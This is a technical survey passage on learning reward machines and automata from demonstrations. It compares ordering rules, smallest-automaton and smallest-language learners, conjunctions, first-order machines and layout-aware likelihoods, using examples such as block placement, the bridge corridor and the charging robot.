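A task like this may not need an automaton to judge success. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, write that methods based on demonstrations are often limited to single-stage tasks, where the machine mainly gives the agent more frequent feedback. Placing blocks is close to that case, since the final picture shows whether the robot succeeded. A reward based only on the final picture would accept every order, so an unneeded ordering constraint could enter only through the intermediate states, which are there to speed up learning.

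Over ten training runs per task, agents with the inferred machines mostly learned as well as agents with hand-written machines that used the blocks' exact positions. The exception was the three-block stack, where the hand-written machine led to higher rewards. For placing three blocks, the inferred machine led to smaller placement errors, because two runs with the hand-written machine failed to learn a good policy.

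The trained agents settled on one path to the goal even when the machine allowed several. If a block on that path became unavailable, the machine would still reward another order, but the agent might not have learned to carry it out. The researchers suggest that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards varied behaviour, might fix this. The arm with the probabilistic automaton has an advantage here because it uses the automaton to plan as conditions change.

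### Comparing sub-goals in pairs

The set rule needs many demonstrations because it learns separately what can follow each set of finished sub-goals. An older rule, from Pardowitz and colleagues, requires step x before step y if x comes before y in every demonstration. Given the demonstrations abcd and badc, it accepts the same four orders as the set rule. Given abcd and dcba, it imposes no constraints and accepts all 24 orders, while the set rule accepts only the two demonstrated.

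The pairwise rule can also accept invalid orderings. Suppose the robot has to finish one stack before starting the other, perhaps because a half-built stack is unstable. If one demonstration builds the left stack first and another builds the right stack first, together they remove every constraint between the stacks, so the pairwise rule allows the robot to alternate between them. The set rule doesn't allow this, because neither demonstration contains a state with one block in each stack.

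Röfer, Stepanova and Valada (2026), in *TaPeR*, tested the pairwise rule on eight household-style tasks of up to 14 steps, such as making three coffees and delivering them on a tray. When the demonstrations varied in order, it was the best method once there were more than about three of them. When the researchers instead picked demonstrations with similar orders, to imitate a person's habits, its F1 score with seven demonstrations was 0.82. Their own method scored 0.92. (F1 here measures how well the learned ordering constraints match the true ones.)

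Their method does better with habitual demonstrators because it also uses information about the objects. If one step picks up a cup and a later one puts it down, there is an obvious reason for the order. If two steps pick up different objects, and neither object is a tool for moving the other, the method multiplies the evidence for an order by 0.05. The result is always below the cutoff of 0.2, so the method drops the ordering constraint however many demonstrations agree on it. It would also drop a real constraint between two such steps if the reason for it didn't involve the objects' movements.

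The method infers the order in which objects must be placed from their relative positions. If the fork is always the same distance from the plate, while its distance from other objects varies, the plate probably had to be there first. This would help little with the MIT dinner table, where every piece had a fixed position, so all the distances were equally regular.

### When earlier order matters later

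The set rule assumes that the future depends only on which sub-goals the robot has finished, not on their order. The charging-station task, in which a wet robot must cross a carpet before it charges, breaks this assumption. Suppose a demonstrator crosses the carpet, goes through water, returns to the carpet to dry and then charges. The Ghent learner records each sub-goal only once, so it drops the second carpet visit and stores "carpet, water, charge". The resulting automaton accepts a robot that charges while wet, even though the demonstration was correct.

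Keeping the repeated event wouldn't help as long as the states are sets. The second visit to the carpet would lead from the set of carpet and water back to the same set, so charging would still be possible before that visit.

Bags would solve the problem for this demonstration, because the robot could charge only after two carpet events and one water event. But suppose a second demonstrator takes two steps on the carpet, enters the water, returns to the carpet and charges. This robot reaches the same counts when it enters the water, and because a bag doesn't record order, the automaton would let it charge while still wet.

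The designer could instead include "wet" as a fact that water makes true and the carpet makes false, much as "has wood" can become false in a planning domain. The designer would have to know in advance that wetness matters. A system that finds its sub-goals in video could discover wetness only if a wet robot looked different from a dry one.

The set rule also assumes that a finished sub-goal stays finished. If a block falls off a stack, the record still lists it as placed. Baert and colleagues' video machine is safer here because it gives the final reward only when the current frame matches the completed structure.

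Shehab and colleagues use a condition that can detect when order matters. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same position after two histories, those histories must lead to different states. For example, a demonstrator next to the charger might head for the carpet after "carpet, water" but charge after "water, carpet". The condition assumes that differences in behaviour come from differences in the reward. Suppose one person always demonstrates abcd and another always demonstrates badc. Then c always follows ab and d always follows ba, so the condition would put ab and ba in different states, and the automaton could reject abdc and bacd merely because the two people had different habits.

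## Learners that prefer small automata or small languages

The merge threshold and the Ghent group's set rule both control generalisation through the steps of the learning procedure. Other learners search for the finished automaton that best satisfies a chosen preference, either for the fewest states or for the fewest accepted traces. Both preferences are reasonable ways to choose among the many automata that fit a set of demonstrations, but neither reliably recovers a task whose events can come in any order.

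### Free order takes more states

An automaton for $k$ events in a fixed order needs $k+1$ states, one for each number of events completed. If the events can come in any order, it needs one for each of the $2^k$ possible sets of finished events, as under the Ghent rule. Two different sets can't share a state, because some continuation finishes the task from one set and not from the other. For five events, the fixed order takes 6 states and the free order takes 32. (These counts leave out the rejecting state that a strict automaton also needs.)

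Tasks with some ordering constraints fall in between, with five states for the iron bridge and nine for the two stacks of two blocks.

A learner that prefers small automata can therefore favour a fixed order even when the data don't support one. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of traces labelled as successes and failures is one of the best-studied problems in the field. Suppose the task is to do $a$ and $b$ in either order, and repeating an event does no harm. The learner gets one success, "ab", and five failures: the empty trace, "a", "b", "aa" and "bb". It gets no label for "ba".

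The correct automaton has four states: nothing yet, $a$ only, $b$ only, and both. But three states are enough to fit the data, with an automaton that stays at the start until $a$ happens and then moves to its accepting state when $b$ happens. That automaton rejects "ba", and so does every other three-state automaton that fits:

- The event $a$ can't lead back to the start, because "ab" would then end in the same state as "b", which is a failure. It must lead to a second non-accepting state, which leaves one state for accepting.
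- The event $b$ can't lead to that second state, because "bb" would then end in the same state as "ab". It must leave the automaton at the start.
- "ba" therefore ends in the same state as "a", which is a failure.

No two-state automaton fits the data, so the learner has to return one of these three-state automata. The unneeded constraint comes entirely from the preference for fewer states. Adding "ba" to the successes would fix this example, because no three-state automaton would then fit the data. But with five free events, the learner will return the correct automaton only after the labelled traces have ruled out every automaton with fewer than 32 states.

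### What successful traces can't rule out

Without failed traces, the smallest automaton that fits the data is even less useful. It has a single accepting state that every event leads back to, so it accepts every trace, and no set of successful traces can rule it out.

A cleverer learner can't fully escape this problem. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every language in a class from positive examples if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one (summarised in Alves, 2021, *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*). To identify a language, the learner may revise its answer as examples arrive, but it must settle on the correct language after finitely many revisions. Gold's result applies to the languages of finite automata because they form such a class.

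The bridge task illustrates the argument. Let $L_1$ contain only "wood, iron, factory", let $L_2$ also allow two loads of wood before the iron, and so on, and let $L_\infty$ allow any number of loads. A teacher repeats the one trace in $L_1$ until the learner settles on $L_1$. If it never does, it has failed to learn $L_1$. The teacher then shows traces from $L_2$ until the learner settles on $L_2$, and continues in this way. A learner that can identify every finite language has to change its answer at every stage. But the whole sequence of traces is also a fair set of examples of $L_\infty$, and the learner never settles on an answer.

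Gold's theorem depends on languages that can grow without limit. If a task has $k$ events that each happen exactly once, only finitely many sets of orders could be correct, and a learner that accepts just the demonstrated orders will eventually be right. But like a prefix tree, it needs a demonstration of every allowed order, which means 120 orders for five free events, and the demonstrations don't show whether any allowed orders are still missing.

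### The smallest language within a size limit

The usual fix limits both the number of states and the size of the language. In *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019) consider the automata with at most $n$ states that accept the demonstrations, and choose one with the smallest language. Bordais and Neider (2025) explain in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that preferring a small language rules out the trivial automaton that accepts everything, and a low enough $n$ rules out the trivial one that accepts only the demonstrations.

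In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) seek an automaton $A$ with at most $n$ states that accepts every trace in a set $P$ of successful traces. Its language $L(A)$ must also be smallest, in the sense that no other automaton with at most $n$ states accepts all of $P$ and has a language strictly contained in $L(A)$. Several languages can be smallest in this sense without any of them containing another, and the learner returns only one.

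With enough demonstrations, this rule finds the intended language, provided that some automaton with at most $n$ states accepts exactly that language. Each demonstrated trace eliminates the candidates that reject it. Since there are finitely many automata with at most $n$ states, eventually every remaining candidate accepts all the intended traces, so the intended language is the smallest one left.

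Preferring the smallest language helps much less when there are few demonstrations. Every candidate has to accept all the demonstrations, so if an automaton with at most $n$ states accepts them and nothing else, it has the smallest possible language and the learner returns it. The learner generalises only when no automaton with at most $n$ states accepts exactly the demonstrations.

If the state limit $n$ is large enough for the true task, the chain for a single demonstration of $k$ different events always fits within it. The chain needs $k+1$ states, and the correct automaton has at least that many because it has to distinguish the same $k+1$ stages. Even if an engineer sets $n$ to the exact number of states in the either-order bridge automaton, the learner still returns the wood-first chain from one wood-first demonstration.

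Several demonstrations may not be enough either. For five free events, the limit must allow at least 32 states besides the rejecting state. Any seven different demonstrations need at most 30 states, because they can share a start state and a final state, and each needs at most four states in between. The learner would accept those seven orders and reject the other 113.

### From "ab" to "ba"

In the smallest example, two events must each happen once, and the automaton has four states if they can happen in either order. The table shows the smallest languages at each limit on the number of states. The limit doesn't count the rejecting state, and "any number" includes zero.

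| Demonstrations | States allowed | Smallest languages |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | every trace |
| ab | 2 | any number of a's, then b; or a, then any number of b's; or any number of repetitions of ab |
| ab | 3 or more | ab |
| ab and ba | 3 | aa, ab, ba and bb; or some infinite languages |
| ab and ba | 4 or more | ab and ba |

No limit on the number of states leads a learner to the correct automaton from "ab" alone. A preference for few states selects the one-state automaton. If the engineer allows three or more states, the smallest language contains only "ab". With two states, there are three possible answers, and all of them wrongly reject "ba". One also wrongly accepts "b" alone, another accepts "a" alone, and the third accepts the empty trace, so it would treat the task as complete before the agent did anything.

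Once someone also demonstrates "ba", four states are enough to give exactly the right language, but three are not. A finite language allows no loops, so "ab" must pass through three different states, which uses up the three-state limit. The event $b$ must then lead from the start to the same middle state as $a$, so the automaton also accepts "aa" and "bb". This is the same mistake as accepting the bridge built from two loads of wood.

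If the language can be infinite, a three-state automaton can reject "aa" and "bb" by returning to the start after each "ab" or "ba". It accepts any sequence of these pairs, such as "abba", and also the empty trace, since its start state has to be accepting. No automaton within the limit accepts a strictly smaller set that includes both demonstrations, so the rule allows this answer too.

The limit $n$ therefore works much like a merge threshold. If it is too high, the learner memorises the demonstrations, and if it is too low, the learner accepts traces that don't complete the task. Four states is the correct limit in this example, but to choose it an engineer would have to know that the order of events didn't matter.

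### Finding the smallest language

Roy and colleagues' algorithm starts with the one-state automaton that accepts everything. It then uses a SAT solver to look for an automaton that has at most $n$ states, accepts every demonstration and has a strictly smaller language than the current one. If the solver finds one, that automaton becomes the current one and the algorithm searches again. Otherwise it stops.

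The conditions track every pair of states that the two automata can reach on the same trace, and require the new automaton to be in a rejecting state whenever the old one is. This ensures that the new language lies inside the old one. To ensure that it is strictly smaller, the solver must also find a trace of at most $n^2$ events that the old automaton accepts and the new one rejects.

The researchers generated 1,000 traces from each of 28 random automata and compared this search with Avellaneda and Petrenko's, which adds artificial negative examples. The new search needed about a seventh as many rounds on average but took about as long overall. The comparison did not measure how often either method recovered the original automaton.

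In a second experiment, which does bear on accuracy, Roy and colleagues adapted the method to formulas in temporal logic and gave it 10,000 traces for each of 12 common patterns. The learned formula was the true one or a stricter one for five patterns, but for the other seven it accepted at least one trace that the true formula rejects. The researchers replaced part of the exact search with a shortcut, so these formulas weren't guaranteed to have the smallest language. Even so, a preference for small languages doesn't guard against accepting too much when there is also a limit on size.

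This research aims to explain the behaviour of systems that can't be inspected directly. For example, from 10,000 traces of a simulated drone, the method learned that a change in yaw always came with a change in roll. This description is useful even if the drone could have flown differently. But a reward has to cover every acceptable way to do the task, including those that nobody has demonstrated, and a close description of past behaviour is a poor guide to what else is acceptable.

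### Counting accepted traces

Bordais and Neider count the traces of at most $2n-2$ events that each automaton accepts, instead of comparing languages directly, and look for the automaton with the lowest count. If two automata with at most $n$ states have different languages, there is always a trace within that length that one accepts and the other rejects. An automaton whose language lies strictly inside another's therefore has a lower count, so an automaton with the lowest count also has a smallest language in the earlier sense.

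They then ask how hard it is to find the lowest count. Their decision problem is whether, given an alphabet of events, a set $P$ of traces and two numbers, $n$ and $k$, some automaton with at most $n$ states accepts every trace in $P$ and accepts at most $k$ traces of up to $2n-2$ events. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed automaton is quick to check, but an efficient method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known.

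The proof also lets a learner find the lowest count by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, with a number of SAT calls that grows only polynomially with $n$ and the number of events. The best known bound for Roy and colleagues' search is exponential, but in practice their search took at most about 20 rounds on the 28 samples and clearly beat Bordais and Neider's own exact method. Counting was more useful for finding a good starting point. Of ten slow cases, three were solved significantly faster by running a quick heuristic search for a low count before the existing algorithm.

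The hardness result applies to finding the language with the lowest count, and finding a smallest language by inclusion might be easier. But computing time doesn't cause the bias against free order, since a perfect solver would return the same answers. Counting makes the bias more systematic, because it also ranks languages that don't contain one another. Their $n$ includes the rejecting state, so the two-state row for "ab" in the table corresponds to $n = 3$ and traces of up to four events. Any number of a's followed by b gives four such traces, as does a followed by any number of b's. Repetitions of "ab" give only three: the empty trace, "ab" and "abab". The counting rule therefore selects the automaton for repetitions of "ab", which accepts the empty trace and so rewards doing nothing. With both demonstrations and $n = 4$, the rule selects the language that includes "aa" and "bb", which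 has four traces.

### A conjunction of small automata

Allowing events in any order takes many states because a single automaton has to track all the events together. Lauffer and colleagues instead learn several small automata and accept a trace only if every automaton accepts it. To require five events in any order, a designer can use five two-state automata, each of which records whether one event has happened.

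| Events | Fixed order, one automaton | Free order, one automaton | Free order, several automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 in total |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 in total |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 10 in total |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 20 in total |

The same method works for partial orders. The bridge task splits into two conditions, "a visit to the factory after collecting wood" and "a visit to the factory after collecting iron". Each condition takes three states, and together they are equivalent to the full task, because the later of the two factory visits comes after both materials. None of the priors over orders in the table-setting experiment could express this task. With two materials, the conjunction has six states, one more than the single automaton. With five materials, the conjunction has 15 states, while the single automaton has 33.

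Lauffer and colleagues describe an agent that does two ordering tasks in parallel, each requiring one colour before another. A single automaton for both tasks needs nine states, and its diagram is hard to read. Their algorithm learned two small automata from labelled traces, one for each ordering.

The algorithm searches combinations of sizes, such as (2, 2) or (1, 3), and keeps every combination that fits the data unless another fitting combination is at least as small in every part and smaller in at least one. On the earlier example, with "ab" as the only success and five short failures, it would keep both (1, 3) and (2, 2). The one-state automaton in (1, 3) has to accept everything, so only the three-state automaton can reject strings and, as before, it rejects "ba".

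Two two-state automata, "$a$ has happened" and "$b$ has happened", together express the correct task. But the pair "$a$ has happened" and "the latest event is $b$" is the same size and fits the same data, yet rejects the valid ordering "ba". Using a conjunction removes the size penalty for allowing either order but doesn't make the learner prefer to allow it, so which pair the learner returns depends on the solver.

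The learner also still needs failures. With successes alone, every automaton in the conjunction could have one state and accept everything.

The main practical obstacle was how long the search took. With ten labelled traces and a limit of ten minutes, Lauffer and colleagues' program could find up to 11 automata for tasks with two symbols and up to 8 for tasks with four. The program starts from a prefix tree, which grows quickly. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) merge the redundant parts of the tree before the search. On one set of traces, this reduced the number of states from about 3.4 million to about 444,000.

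Their construction never merges the beginnings of failed traces, because if two failures shared a state, the solver would treat them as one and could accidentally accept one while rejecting the other. Of 1,090 sets of examples with four symbols, the older program found a conjunction of three automata for 129, and the new one found one for all of them. Where both programs succeeded and took at least five seconds, the new one was between 1.4 and 80.3 times as fast.

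Meng and colleagues also introduce a version that minimises the total number of states and lets the algorithm decide how many automata to use. This brings back the preference for fixed order in a weaker form. Five events take 6 states in a fixed order and 10 in any order, so the fixed order saves 4 states instead of 26. On the example with "ab" as the only success, the algorithm tries a total of two states and then three. At three it finds a single automaton that rejects "ba" and stops, so it never reaches the four-state answer with two automata.

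The scaling tests in both papers measured time, memory and size rather than how well the learned automata matched the task behind the examples. One small experiment by Lauffer and colleagues does offer evidence about that match. They put their learner inside an existing search method that starts from demonstrations and guesses which other traces would succeed or fail. The task had the same form as the charging-station robot's. The version that learned a single automaton had returned one that accepted incorrect traces. The new version took about the same time and returned three small automata whose conjunction captured the task exactly. This is only one task, and the conjunction avoided the mistake of accepting too much, so the result doesn't show that conjunctions recover free orders from demonstrations.

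### Conditions about every object of a kind

When the free events involve objects of the same kind, a learner can use an even shorter description. "Visit all the yellow checkpoints" describes the same task whether there are two checkpoints or twenty. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) introduces first-order reward machines, whose transitions can have conditions such as "every yellow checkpoint" or "some blue checkpoint".

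A "some" condition replaces several parallel transitions between the same two states, one for each blue checkpoint, with a single transition. An "every" condition replaces all the intermediate states. To evaluate it, the machine stores the events since it entered its current state and moves to the next state once they include every yellow checkpoint, in any order.

This compresses the automaton, but the agent still has to track which checkpoints remain, so Ardon and colleagues add one indicator to its input for each yellow checkpoint. With six checkpoints, the policy still has to handle 64 combinations. The smaller automaton is easier to learn, but the policy still has to find a good route.

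They tested the method on a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints and a goal cell, and compared it with a learner for ordinary reward machines. Both learners use a program that finds logical rules consistent with the agent's successful and unsuccessful traces, and prefer the solution with the fewest rules. The table gives the time the final call to this program took to find the correct machine.

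| Task | Ordinary reward machine | First-order reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| visit all yellow checkpoints (there are two), then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, without touching lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| visit any blue checkpoint, then all yellow ones, then number 7, then the goal | none within an hour | 12.8 s |

The benefit is large in the two tasks with an "all yellow" condition. In the green task, both machines have the same number of states and take almost the same time to learn. In the longest task, the ordinary machine needs only two more states than the first-order one but twice as many transitions, which is enough to make the search fail.

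An "every" condition also reverses the preference for fixed order. For the first task, an ordinary machine needs four states if the two yellow checkpoints come in a fixed order and five if the order is free. A first-order machine with an "all yellow" condition needs three. Minimizing states or rules therefore favors the free order, even if every successful trace visits the checkpoints in the same order. If the task does require that order, the learner needs unsuccessful traces to discover it.

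The shortcut works only when the free events are all the objects of one kind. The machine checks a condition about a particular object, or about some object of a kind, against only the latest event. "Wood and iron in either order" would therefore still need a diamond of states, unless the labelling function reported both as, say, materials. If grass were also a material, "collect all materials" would be wrong for the iron bridge, because the machine would give no reward until the agent had also collected grass.

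Ardon and colleagues also reused the machine and policies learned with two yellow checkpoints on grids with four and six, without changing the machine. An ordinary machine would have needed 17 states for four checkpoints and 65 for six, and the ordinary machine for two checkpoints would have let the agent finish after visiting only the original two.

The policies transferred less completely. Each state of the machine has its own policy, so the researchers could keep the one for reaching the goal and retrain only the one for visiting the yellow checkpoints, starting from its earlier version. These agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch. When the researchers retrained both policies, the gain was moderate with four checkpoints and marginal with six. A single policy shared by all states failed on the new grids.

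Successful transfer also depends on learning the right general rule. On a grid whose only yellow checkpoints are 0 and 1, "visit all yellow checkpoints" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" accept the same traces, so training there cannot distinguish them. The preference for fewer rules selects "all yellow", as Ardon and colleagues intended. If someone had wanted only those two checkpoints, the transferred machine would withhold reward on the larger grids until the agent had visited two or four others that the task didn't require.

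## Grid-world demonstrations: required order or convenient route

A person who collects iron before wood may be following a rule of the task, or may simply have started closer to the iron. The trace is the same either way, so a learner that sees only traces can't tell which. A learner that also has a map can estimate how likely the person would have been to take the same route if the order had been free. A long detour to collect the iron first is good evidence of a rule, while a shortest route is very weak evidence.

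### Two routes through the corridor

In the Craft World corridor, iron first costs 7 steps and wood first costs 13. Suppose a demonstrator considers the shortest route for each order and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{cost})$. If the task allows either order,

$$P(\text{iron first}) = \frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-7}+e^{-13}} \approx 0.9975.$$

If the task requires one order, the demonstrator follows it with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that the demonstrator would follow that same order if the task also allowed others. One demonstration multiplies the odds that its order is required by this ratio.

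| Order demonstrated | Probability if either order is allowed | Probability if this order is required | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron first | 0.9975 | 1 | 1.00 |
| wood first | 0.0025 | 1 | 404 |

Repeated demonstrations of the convenient order add almost no evidence that the order is required. After 71 iron-first demonstrations, as many as in the table-setting experiment, the odds of an iron-first rule would rise by a factor of only 1.19. Under Shah and colleagues' likelihood, which does not account for the layout, the odds would double 71 times.

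This model gives a doubling for a demonstrator who doesn't care about distance. If we multiply the cost by a coefficient $\beta$, the two ratios become $1+e^{-6\beta}$ and $1+e^{6\beta}$, and both equal 2 at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are 1.5 and 2.8, so a detour is strong evidence only if the demonstrator cares about distance.

Habit also weakens the evidence. If one person in ten always collects wood first, whatever the distance, the ratio for a wood-first demonstration falls from 404 to about 10.

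The ratio for iron first is still slightly above 1 (1.0025 before rounding). A convenient route is never evidence against a rule it happens to obey, so with such demonstrations the choice between a fixed and a free order depends on the prior.

### Demonstrators and random walkers

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who devised the charging-station task, introduced a likelihood that depends on the layout. It compares the demonstrator with an agent that chooses its actions at random in the same grid. Let $p$ be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate specification and $q$ the probability that random actions satisfy it. Each demonstration contributes

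$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

provided that $p \ge q$, since the method assumes that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate, the contribution is $\ln(1/q)$, so a specification that is hard to satisfy by accident gets more credit. This is the size principle again, except that the layout now determines how large each specification is.

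In a world without chance events, the model treats all successful walks as equally likely, so distance matters only through the time limit. In the corridor, 470 of the 8,192 possible 13-step walks build the bridge in time. Iron comes first in 469 of them and wood in one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 470 for a wood-first demonstration and 1.002 for an iron-first one, close to the figures for the $\exp(-\text{cost})$ demonstrator. With unlimited time, a random walker reaches the iron first three times in four, and the ratios become 4 and 1.33, so a generous time limit can make a detour much weaker evidence that the order is required.

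The charging-station experiment started with the requirements that the robot recharge and avoid lava. The learner had to find one more rule among 930 candidates, using five demonstrations. In about 95 seconds, it returned exactly the drying rule, which requires a wet robot to cross the carpet before charging.

The researchers contrasted this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward for each situation. In a simpler version without water, the learned rewards led an agent safely to a charger. When the researchers removed one charging tile, the best route under the same rewards went through lava. A rule such as "never touch lava" stays the same when the layout changes.

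By a theorem, a candidate always scores at least as high as any broader candidate that accepts the same demonstrations. This made the search fast, because the program had to calculate $q$ for only 172 of the 930 candidates.

The theorem also favours unneeded ordering constraints. Given "iron first" and "either order" as candidates and only iron-first demonstrations, the method would return "iron first" on the basis of 470 walks against 469. Modelling the layout makes the evidence for the unneeded order tiny, but it is still enough to decide the result when no prior favours "either order".

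### Slips and failed demonstrations

The random-walk comparison also goes wrong when actions have uncertain results, because it lets the predicted demonstrator plan as if they already knew the outcome of each future slip. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces this demonstrator with one who knows only what has happened so far.

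Their model works backwards from the end of the episode. A finished history $h$ has value $\theta$ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. Earlier values come from

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[V(h') \mid h,a], \qquad V(h) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(h,a)},$$

where $h'$ is the history after action $a$ and its random outcome. The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $e^{Q(h,a)-V(h)}$, so actions with better prospects are exponentially more likely. The rationality coefficient $\theta$ controls how strong this preference is, and the learner adjusts it until the predicted success rate matches the observed one. The corridor's $\exp(-\text{cost})$ demonstrator is a simplified relative, with a cost per step in place of a reward for success.

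One test used a single failed demonstration, in which an agent heading for a charger slipped off course. The true task was to reach a charger while avoiding lava. The new model rated this task more than three times as likely as either requirement alone or a specification that accepts everything, while the older model ranked it last.

In the main experiment, the learner got six demonstrations of the charging-station task and was not told that one of them had failed. The robot had ten steps and slipped left with probability 1/32. The table gives the log-likelihood of the demonstrations relative to a specification that accepts everything.

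| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| avoid lava | −22 |
| dry before recharging | −10 |
| recharge | 5 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| recharge, and dry first if wet | 15 |
| all three rules | 27 |

Adding the drying rule to "avoid lava and recharge" raises the log-likelihood by 23, which multiplies the likelihood by about ten billion. Without that rule, the trips to the carpet would be pointless detours, so this is a larger version of the wood-first case.

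The experiment shows that the model can recognise an ordering constraint the task requires. It doesn't test whether the model would reject an unnecessary one, because none of the eight specifications the researchers compared included one.

Calculating these values step by step would be slow, because four directions, two outcomes for each move and ten steps produce about a billion histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge histories that have the same possible futures and skip decisions that can't affect success. The resulting diagram has 577 nodes for the full task, and its size grows at most linearly with episode length.

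### Searching for an automaton

Both methods need a list of candidates, and the number of possible automata is infinite. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, replaced the list with a search, known as DISS. It looks for the automaton $\varphi$ with the lowest energy,

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + w \cdot \big(-\ln P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \varphi)\big).$$

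The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton, and depends mostly on its transitions. The other term, the surprise of the demonstrations, is large if a planner with that automaton would rarely produce them. The weight $w$ was 1 in the experiments. The energy is low when a short description of the task, plus a short description of what the person did given that task, accounts for the data.

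The search repeats three steps:

1. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the current labelled traces, and the program picks one at random, favouring small ones. At the start there are no labels.
2. A planner computes how a demonstrator with that automaton would behave. The program finds the points where the real demonstrator's choices are most surprising and samples an alternative path that leaves the demonstration at one of them.
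3. The program reverses the label of that path and adds it to the examples. If the candidate accepted an attractive alternative that the person passed up, the new label marks it as a failure.

Suppose the current automaton requires only "avoid lava and recharge". In one demonstration, the wind blows the robot into the water, and it then detours to the carpet. The planner predicts that it will head straight for the charger, so DISS labels "water, charger" as a failure. The next automaton has to reject that trace, and one of the simplest ways is to require the carpet between the water and the charger.

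Some of these conjectured failures will be wrong, so the program sometimes rejects a new candidate with higher energy, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the better earlier candidates.

Both experiments used an 8 by 8 grid in which wind pushed the robot down with probability 1/32. In the first, DISS received two complete demonstrations and could return any automaton over the four tile colours. In the second, it received one unfinished demonstration and was given the rules that the robot had to recharge and avoid lava. It learned the drying rule in both, and when given the other two rules it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds.

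The researchers compared DISS with a program that tried automata in order of size and with a version of DISS that picked its points of departure at random. DISS found low-energy automata in fewer rounds than either. The savings in time were smaller because most of the time went to planning. With two demonstrations, DISS took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for the search by size and 764 for the random version.

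Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed empty cells and repeated colours from the labelled traces. The automata therefore could not count steps and so could not infer a deadline, whereas Watanabe and colleagues' learner had inferred one.

However, preferring small automata brings back the problem with free order. Suppose an engineer scores automata for the bridge corridor by energy, with the $\exp(-\text{cost})$ demonstrator as the planner. The agent can collect each material only once, every demonstration collects iron first, and each transition uses enough bits to specify two states and one of three events.

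| Automaton | Size | Surprise per demonstration | Energy after 1 | Energy after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factory | 3.6 | 2.13 | 5.7 | 24.9 |
| iron, then factory | 9.5 | 0.002 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| iron, wood, factory | 16.8 | 0 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| both in either order, then factory | 31.1 | 0.002 | 31.1 | 31.2 |

After one or two demonstrations, "factory" has the lowest energy, because a two-step detour to the iron isn't surprising enough to outweigh the penalty for a larger automaton. From the third on, "iron, then factory" does. The wood lies on the way from the iron to the factory, so a person who didn't need it would walk the same route. "Iron, wood, factory", which includes the unneeded constraint, has a tiny advantage in likelihood that would give it the lowest energy only after about 2,900 demonstrations.

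The correct automaton is never selected, because it is the largest and the demonstrations are at least as surprising under it as under "iron, then factory". Raising $w$ therefore wouldn't help. Here a learner that models the layout avoids the unneeded order at first, but only by dropping the wood requirement. It would then reward an agent for reaching the factory without wood in any layout where the wood is out of the way.

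### What one layout can reveal

More demonstrations help only if the layout allows traces that the competing automata reward differently. In the corridor where the iron lies between the agent and the wood, the iron-first and either-order automata give the same reward on every trace that can occur. If the iron is moved beyond the wood, only the either-order automaton rewards the direct route.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, make this limit precise. They call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal agents would act with the same probabilities in every position after every possible history of events. Observing an optimal agent in that environment cannot distinguish such machines, so a learner can at best identify the set of machines equivalent to the true one.

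Policy-equivalent machines can still describe different tasks. When the grid has one load of wood and one of iron, a machine that requires any two materials before the factory is policy-equivalent to the correct machine for the bridge. If a second load of wood is added, the first machine will reward a bridge made of wood alone.

Their algorithm starts from the agent's policy, including its probabilities for rare actions. A SAT solver then looks for the smallest machine that assigns different states to any two histories if the agent acts differently after them in the same position. The algorithm uses only histories up to some length, or depth, so a machine that fits them may be wrong about longer ones.

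The researchers proved that a depth of $|S|\,u^2$ is always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $u$ is the largest number of states the machine might have. The reasoning, which Shehab and colleagues also use in their 2026 paper, is to run the true machine and a candidate side by side. Each moment has a position, a true state and a candidate state, so there are at most $|S|\,u^2$ combinations. Any history longer than $|S|\,u^2$ must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So if the two machines ever differ, they differ on a history no longer than $|S|\,u^2$.

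In practice, much less depth can be enough. For a task of patrolling four rooms in a fixed order on a 16-cell grid, the bound was 256, but histories of length 6 already determined the machine, apart from the names of its states. The researchers then put a hallway between the rooms. The new grid had only 9 cells, but the learner needed a depth of 9. To reach the last stage of the patrol, the agent now had to produce "A, hallway, B, hallway, C" instead of "A, B, C", so longer histories were needed to tell the later stages apart.

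The researchers could not recover some distinctions between states at the depths they tried. In a block-stacking task with a forbidden arrangement, the agent acted at random both after finishing and after failing permanently, because its actions could no longer change its reward. A three-state machine that merged success with failure fitted the behaviour, although the true machine had four states. When the researchers allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the histories of length 8.

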